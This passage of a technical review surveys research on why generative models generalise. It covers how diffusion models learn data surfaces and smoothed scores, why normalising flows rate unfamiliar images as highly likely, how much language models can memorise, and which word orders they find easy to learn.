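Here k is the dimension of the surface, and K is the typical change in a point's distance from the surface when the kernel shifts that point. The reach τ is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. For a sphere, the reach equals the radius.

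The theorem requires K to be below τ/96. For a 20-dimensional surface, a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation h in each of 3,072 pixel values gives K ≈ 55h, so h could be at most about 1/5,000 of the reach τ. The constant 96 may be pessimistic, but small changes to thousands of pixels add up. A network that smooths mainly along the surface would avoid this problem.

Farghly and colleagues tested the idea on compressed codes of handwritten digits, with 100 images of the digit 4 as the training set. As they smoothed the score more, the samples changed from copies into new images that still looked like a 4. Samples from a kernel density estimator deteriorated quickly, and their distance from the other 4s grew as fast as their distance from the training images.

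The amount of smoothing also affects which surface the samples follow. For points on a wavy circle, light smoothing preserved the waves, stronger smoothing produced a plain circle, and still stronger smoothing moved the samples to the centre. With sparse data, several surfaces fit the same training points, and the inductive bias determines which one the samples follow.

The denoiser error in Kaiser and Kollmann's experiment with points on a circle amounts to smoothing the density. Their model is the exact denoiser for training points blurred by Gaussian noise, so its samples are training points plus random shifts in all directions. The experiment therefore does not explain how a network can keep its samples on a thin surface.

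### The surface before the distribution along it

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show that at low noise the score contains much more information about where the surface lies than about how the data are distributed along it. Near the surface, the log-density of the noisy data is approximately

log p_σ(y) = -r²/(2σ²) + log p(y*) + c,

where y* is the point on the surface nearest to y, p is the density along the surface, and c collects terms that do not depend on p. When σ falls by a factor of ten, the coefficient of r² becomes a hundred times larger, while the term with p stays the same.

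A model can therefore find the surface despite large errors. Li and colleagues prove that a model's samples concentrate on the surface as long as the error in its score grows more slowly than 1/σ². Recovering p as well requires the error to shrink to zero. If the error stays at a constant size, the samples could follow any smooth distribution on the surface. A model of faces could then generate only realistic faces but get the proportions of young and old people wrong.

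In one experiment, a transformer was trained on points from an ellipse, and its score at σ = 0.01 was used to generate samples. Even in this simple case, their distribution along the ellipse differed substantially from the true one. The theory also has important limits. It considers the largest error near the surface, whereas training reduces the average squared error. It does not cover how errors accumulate during generation or how much data a network needs.

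*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* supplies rates for the amount of data. Let k be the dimension of the surface and β its smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With n training points, the model can locate the surface to within about n^(-β/k). Its samples also cover the surface down to patches of radius

n^(-β/(4k)),

meaning that every patch of this size receives at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The training points themselves leave gaps of about n^(-1/k), so the model covers the surface more finely if β is above 4. For k = 20 and β = 8, a hundred times as much data reduces the error in the surface's location by a factor of 6.3, the patch size by 1.6 and the gaps between training points by 1.3.

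These rates do not depend on how smooth the density along the surface is. But the theorem assumes that the low-noise score always points to the nearest point on some smooth surface of known dimension. This assumption builds much of the desired bias into the model, and no one has shown that U-Nets or transformers have that bias. In the paper's experiments, trained networks did follow the expected order, with samples approaching the surface early in training and copying becoming common only later.

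### Ridges in the training data

The results above assume that the data lie on a true surface. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (He, Qiu and Tao, 2026) instead defines a surface from the training set, as the ridges of the log-density obtained by adding noise to the training points. On a ridge, the log-density is at a maximum in all but a few directions, like the height along the crest of a mountain range.

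They divide generation into three stages. A sample first moves near a ridge, then aligns with it, and finally slides along it towards a training point. The network's error across the ridge determines how closely the sample aligns, and its error along the ridge determines how far from a training point the sample can stop. A network can therefore generate new points on a ridge if it is accurate across the ridge and less accurate along it.

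For two training points, the ridge is the line through them. He and colleagues placed points at (-3, 0) and (3, 0) and trained random-features models with three weightings of the noise levels. All three models generated samples very close to the line. The weighting with the most emphasis on low noise produced samples near the training points, while the one with the least produced samples spread out between them. With four training points at the corners of a square, the samples gathered along the edges. With three points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the samples followed a curved ridge, so the paths between training points need not be straight.

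He and colleagues then trained a network on compressed codes of the handwritten digits 4 and 8. Over 200 generated samples, the average distance to the ridge fell for most of the process and levelled off after about 900 steps. Movement along the ridge slowed more gradually and became negligible only near the end. These results match the predicted stages, but they do not show whether the new samples are good digits, since an image partway along a ridge from a 4 to an 8 may be neither.

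### Noise in the training targets

Researchers disagree about why networks smooth the score. Vastola attributes much of the smoothing to noise in the training targets. The target for each noisy image is the single training image it came from, not the weighted mean that the best denoiser returns.

In the two-point example, the variance of this target at a given y is

1 - tanh²(y/σ²).

At σ = 0.3, the variance of the training target is 1 halfway between the two points and about 10^-9 at either point. A network trained on a finite number of such targets therefore makes its largest random errors in the gaps between training points. Vastola calculates the distribution that a model generates on average over many possible training runs, and finds that these errors act like extra noise during generation, which moves samples into the gaps. One of Vastola's models also generates new points without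 a network. Its sampler has access to the whole training set, but at each step it uses a randomly drawn training image in addition to the weighted mean.

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, argue that this cannot be the main explanation for images. In flow matching, where the network learns a velocity, the noisy image at time t is (1 - t) times the noise plus t times the clean image, which corresponds to a noise level of σ = (1 - t)/t. They compared the exact average velocity with the single-image target for 256 noisy CIFAR-10 images at each of several times. The two already pointed in almost the same direction by t = 0.2, when σ is still 4. From then on, the target contains almost no noise, because one training image has nearly all the weight in the average. On a two-dimensional dataset of the same size, the two aligned much later.

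Training a network on the exact average velocity removes the noise from its targets. On CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, networks trained this way generalised about as well as networks trained on the ordinary, noisy targets, and sometimes better. Networks can therefore generalise on these datasets without noisy targets.

This result conflicts with Vastola's explanation of why image models generalise, but not with the mathematics behind it. The target variance Vastola describes is large in the gaps between training points, whereas Bertrand and colleagues measured the variance at noisy training images. Noisy training points often fall in those gaps in two dimensions, but at moderate noise they almost never do in thousands of dimensions. Training on images therefore rarely includes the inputs where the target varies most. Target noise could still matter for data with few dimensions.

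Bertrand and colleagues attribute generalisation to the network's failure to learn the exact velocity. They trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network's error grew with the number of images, mainly around t = 0.15 and near t = 1, and its samples clearly differed from the training images once the set reached about 3,000.

To find out which of these errors matters, Bertrand and colleagues generated images by following the exact velocity until a time τ and the network afterwards. With τ up to 0.2, the images were as different from the training set as those generated by the network alone. With τ at 0.4 or more, they were almost the same as those generated by the exact velocity alone, which are copies of training images. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that generalisation happens early. However, the network's later errors must matter too, because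 a sampler that followed the network first and the exact velocity afterwards would still end on a training image. The early error keeps a sample from being steered towards one particular training image, and the later error keeps it from ending on the nearest one.

### Where networks miss the empirical score

A network can generate new images even if it approximates the empirical score accurately for some inputs. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares pretrained transformers of four sizes with the empirical score, both within the region of inputs that a network is likely to see during training and outside it. Larger models matched the empirical score better inside this region but differed from it more outside.

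The ramp in the two-point example likewise agrees with the empirical denoiser close to the training points, where nearly all the noisy training data lie, and differs from it in the middle. A smoothed denoiser can therefore have a low training loss. This also explains how large models can fit their objective well and still generate new images, since generated samples pass through regions that training hardly covers.

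A network still fitted the empirical score selectively even when the true distribution was Gaussian, although it could have learned the Gaussian's linear score everywhere. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* leaves the explanation to future theoretical work.

The effect of size is consistent with Marion and Wu's finding that larger networks generated better samples before they began copying. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that larger networks began copying earlier, because copying requires a network to follow the empirical score in the regions that generated samples pass through. The size comparison used pretrained models, so it does not show how the difference outside the training region changes as a network approaches its memorisation time.

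## Biases of normalising flows and autoregressive models

Normalising flows and autoregressive models compute the density of any given image or text, whereas a diffusion model defines its density only implicitly. Researchers can therefore see directly which inputs have high density under flows and autoregressive models, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

### What each structure rewards

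A flow maps an image x to z = f(x), which should look like Gaussian noise. Its density is

log q(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. Many flows use coupling layers, which make the determinant cheap to compute. A coupling layer splits the values of an image into two parts. It leaves the part a unchanged and turns each value b in the other part into

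b' = (b + t(a)) exp(s(a)),

where a neural network computes t and s from a. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the outputs s.

An affine coupling layer leaves some values, a, unchanged and maps each remaining value b to b' = (b + t(a))exp(s(a)). The value's contribution to the log-density is the Gaussian log-density of b' plus s(a). *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) points out that maximising this sum rewards predicting b from a. A large s raises the second term, but it also enlarges b' and so lowers the Gaussian density, unless -t(a) is close to b. If a single layer's typical prediction error is ε, the best s is -log ε, and the value contributes -log ε - 1/2 to the log-density, apart from a constant. Halving the error therefore adds one bit per value. In the common checkerboard arrangement, every changed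 pixel has unchanged neighbours, which are usually its best predictors.

An autoregressive model uses the chain rule of probability:

log q(x) = Σ_t log q(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1)).

An autoregressive model is trained to predict each value from earlier values only. If the network learned every conditional probability exactly, the order of the values would not matter, but real networks learn some orders more easily than others.

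The autoregressive loss constrains a model's output only after prefixes that occur in the training data, whereas the denoising loss determines the output for every input. After any other prefix, an autoregressive model's output depends on its inductive bias. However, a model that fits the training data perfectly still reproduces training examples when it generates without a prompt, because it never produces a prefix that is not in the training data.

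### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectation that a density model gives low density to images unlike its training data. The model was Glow, a flow built from coupling layers. The table gives the average number of bits per value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

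| Training set | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, assigned higher log-density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, by about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. A VAE and an autoregressive image model showed the same effect with house numbers and with digits. Averaging five flows did not remove the effect, and it was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per value.

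Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the determinant was the cause, since it was higher for house numbers. But a flow whose determinant is the same for every image also assigned house numbers higher density. For this flow, they approximated the log-density around the mean image and found that the difference in log-density between the two datasets depends on their variances. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and about 18% less total pixel variance, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest.

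A simple calculation suggests that pixel variance is only a small part of the explanation. If the model were a Gaussian with independent pixels of variance v, test images with variance w would gain

d(1 - w/v)/2

nats. With the measured variances this is about 390 bits, or 12% of Glow's gap. Correlations between pixels can supply much more. Neighbouring pixels rarely differ much in photographs, so a model that has learned this gives a far higher density to images with large areas of even colour, and house numbers have many such areas.

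### Local prediction instead of content

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers of RealNVP, an earlier flow. After training on images of clothing, the layers predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothing, because a pixel surrounded by black is probably black in either dataset.

They then replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, which leaves most of the predicted pixels without visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the missing half poorly, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing can't infer half a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about one half in the other, which later layers decoded. This encoding also works for any structured image.

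Making both shortcuts harder to use improved the ranking. In one design, information had to pass through three layers before it could help predict the part of the image it came from. The flow then gave clothing a higher average density than digits, though the average for faces was still slightly lower than for house numbers. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers had similar effects.

The largest improvement came from training flows on the features of a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers separated the kind of images they were trained on from other images almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher density than a random house number 73% of the time. But the classifier had already learned to recognise objects, so these results don't show that a flow could learn to recognise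 them from pixels.

More capacity would not solve the problem, because flows can already give a second dataset low density when explicitly trained to do so. Maximum likelihood depends only on the density of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of other images, another density has the same values on the training set and arbitrarily high values on the other images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the flow's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

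Ren and colleagues attribute the high densities to image backgrounds and propose dividing the model's likelihood by the likelihood under a separate background model. Serrà and colleagues attribute them to the simplicity of the images and correct for each image's complexity. Local prediction can explain both observations, since plain backgrounds and simple images are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels.

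A third approach starts from the difference between high density and high probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at zero, yet almost all its samples lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing whether a batch of images has a typical density instead of a high one. The test fails if the unfamiliar images have similar densities to the familiar ones. The difference between density and probability also means that the true density of CIFAR-10 could be higher at images of house numbers than at its own images, in which case the flows would not be wrong. Changing the architecture shows that the bias affects the ranking, but without the true density, nobody knows which ranking is correct.

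### Normalised densities from a denoiser

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the energy U(y, t), the negative log-density of a noisy image y at noise variance t = σ².

Ordinary denoising fits only the gradient of U with respect to the image, which leaves the relative heights of separate peaks undetermined. Suppose the data are +1 with probability 0.9 and -1 with probability 0.1. At low noise, the score near each point is the same as it would be with equal probabilities. At high noise the peaks merge, and the larger one shifts the result towards itself. Guth and colleagues use this by also fitting the derivative with respect to the noise variance,

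∂U/∂t = E[d/(2t) - ‖y - x‖²/(2t²) | y],

where x is the clean image. This makes the densities at different noise levels consistent. At the highest noise level the density is almost Gaussian, with a known entropy, and that fixes the one remaining constant. On a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, this dual score matching recovered the true density, whereas fitting the score alone did not.

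On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, the model needed 3.36 bits per value for test images. Earlier models ranged from 2.99 to 3.81, but differences in image preparation can shift such results by half a bit or more. Training took 120 hours, compared with 32 for an ordinary score network, but the model computes the densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the score network takes more than three hours.

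Guth and colleagues also trained pairs of models on separate sets of images. With 100 images each, the two models assigned very different densities to the same image. With 100,000 each, the densities were nearly identical, although high-density images needed more data than others to reach this agreement. Models trained on separate data can therefore agree on densities as well as on generated images, though they could still share a bias.

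### No concentration of probability

In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all samples have about the same log-density, because the log-density is a sum of many independent terms. For a Gaussian with 4,096 independent pixels, the standard deviation of the log-density is √(d/2), or 45 nats, so densities typically vary by a factor of about 10^20. In measurements by Guth and colleagues, the densities of greyscale ImageNet test images span a factor of about 10^14,000.

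Images of small objects on blank backgrounds have the highest density, and images of dense textures have the lowest. Textured images still appear in the dataset because vastly more of them are possible, which almost exactly compensates for their low density. The log-densities closely follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that usually describes the maximum of many random values, and nobody has explained why. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise with a different variance in each direction.

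Density within ImageNet varies by more than 11 bits per pixel, while Glow's gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers was about one bit per value. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that density mostly reflects how plain or textured an image is. A density threshold would then be a poor test of whether an image resembles the training data, even for a model without coupling layers. However, the U-Net used to compute these densities could share the flows' bias towards local regularity.

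Guth and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the data have around each image. They divided the denoiser's squared error by the noise variance. This ratio counts the directions in which the denoiser cannot remove noise. The dimension was low around plain images but close to the full 4,096 around textured ones, and it changed with the noise level. Theories that place all images on a surface of one fixed dimension therefore leave out much of the variation. The measured dimensions are also too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

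### How much a language model can store

Language models are density estimators over text. Most are autoregressive and predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that assigns probability q(x) to a text x can be used to compress it to about -log₂ q(x) bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this to separate memorisation from generalisation. They compare the trained model q with a reference model r that approximates the true distribution of text. The unintended memorisation of a passage x is

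max(0, log₂(q(x)/r(x))).

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. A correct answer to a sum does not count as memorised if the reference model predicts it equally well. But the measure depends on the reference, because any general pattern the reference model has missed counts as memorisation.

"How much do language models memorize?" measures capacity by training small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits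 per parameter.

The figure is specific to this set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of weights added to pretrained language models and found at least 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. Its training runs were short, so the true capacity may be higher.

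On real text, the test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the information exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store passages separately has to use what the passages have in common. This result resembles the capacity thresholds for diffusion models, but it describes networks after long training. A larger network could still generalise earlier in training, before it memorises, as the U-Nets of Favero and colleagues did.

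At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that no one can tell from the loss on an average passage whether such a model was trained on it. They removed duplicates from their data, so the prediction does not cover passages that occur many times.

### Learning "impossible" languages

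Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that languages no human could acquire are as easy for language models to learn as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English text and training GPT-2 small, an autoregressive transformer, on each version with five random seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

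Of the word orders, unaltered English was the easiest for the models to learn. Sentences shuffled at random were the hardest, followed by sentences shuffled by a fixed rule for each sentence length. Sentences shuffled only within short windows were easier, and smaller windows were easier than larger ones. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than their control. In another set of languages, the marker for a verb's number came four words or tokens after the verb. The models learned this counting rule, but less well than a marker placed directly after the verb.

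*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the difficult languages are more complex or more random. This is true of random shuffling, which destroys information that no learner could recover. But a fixed shuffle is reversible, so a perfect learner would reach the same perplexity as on English. The fixed-shuffle experiment resembles the one by Kadkhodaie and colleagues with shuffled faces, except that they used the same permutation for every face, whereas the language model has to learn a separate one for each sentence length. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the ranking of languages by impossibility is arbitrary, because there is no measure of how far each one departs from a real language.

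Kallini and colleagues suspect that the relevant bias is towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measure this with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m - 1 symbols before it.

For example, two languages can both consist of random bits that each occur twice, and so carry half a bit of information per symbol, but differ in where they place the copies. If each copy immediately follows the original bit, as in 001100, the next bit equals the previous one 75% of the time, and the 2-local entropy is 0.81 bits. If the whole string comes first and its copy afterwards, the previous bit is almost no help in predicting the next one, and the 2-local entropy is close to 1 bit.

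Someya and colleagues applied reversible shuffles to English, which changed its local entropy but not its total entropy. Transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time) learned less well as local entropy rose. The same trend appeared in artificial languages generated by random automata, so it is not specific to English or to the choice of shuffles.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the GPT-2 comparison in nine languages with six alterations each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. It was easier than a version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine languages, but easier than fully reversed text in only two. Reversal hardly changes local entropy, because on average a word is as uncertain given the words after it as given those before it. The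 swap and reversal results therefore fit a preference for locality better than a preference for human languages.

Locality does not explain all the results. In most of Ziv and colleagues' comparisons the learning curves almost coincided, whereas Kallini and colleagues found clear differences for shuffled sentences. Ziv and colleagues tokenised text differently and omitted learning-rate warm-up, and they acknowledge that such choices could reverse the outcome. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported a loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, but from a single training run for each. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the tests to several languages and found some human-like preferences, but not full agreement.

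*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), co-written by some of Kallini's co-authors, argues that it is more informative to study where models succeed and fail than to decide whether they can learn impossible languages. It also argues that biases such as information locality may be useful for many tasks besides language.

### Training repeatedly on limited text

A language model can also use masked diffusion, restoring hidden tokens instead of hidden pixels. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared such models with autoregressive ones over many passes through the same text. Earlier work had found that training autoregressive models for up to four passes over the same data is nearly as good as training them on fresh data. The diffusion models benefited more from repetition and overtook the autoregressive models once training used enough computation.

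Masking is a plausible reason for the diffusion models' advantage. An autoregressive model makes the same 64 predictions from a 64-token passage on every pass, while masking can hide the tokens in 2^64 ways. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to this random removal of tokens rather than to the diffusion objective. Autoregressive models matched or outperformed diffusion models when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the input or network. The advantage therefore seems to come from varying the training inputs, which is possible with either kind of model.

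### Which mechanisms have a tested counterpart

| Mechanism in image diffusion | Counterpart in flows, dual score matching or language models |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity prevents copying | Tested in language models |
| More data delays copying | Tested in autoregressive and diffusion models of text |
| Output depends mostly on nearby values | Tested in flows and language models |
| Models trained on separate data agree | Tested for dual score matching |
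| Harmonic bases | Not tested |
| Mosaics of training patches | Not tested |
| Smoothed score | Not tested |

The match is loose even for locality. A diffusion model's window shrinks as the noise falls, but flows and autoregressive models have no noise level that could control a window in this way. The language experiments also do not separate the effect of the network from that of the training objective, and Kallini and colleagues attribute the bias to the objective.

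Harmonic bases come from the Jacobian of a denoiser, whereas a flow's Jacobian is that of the map from images to noise. A smoothed score has no direct equivalent for text, because there are no values between two symbols. Flows are a better place to look for a smoothed score, since differentiating log q(x) gives the flow's score. One could compare this with the empirical score at low noise, but none of these studies did so.
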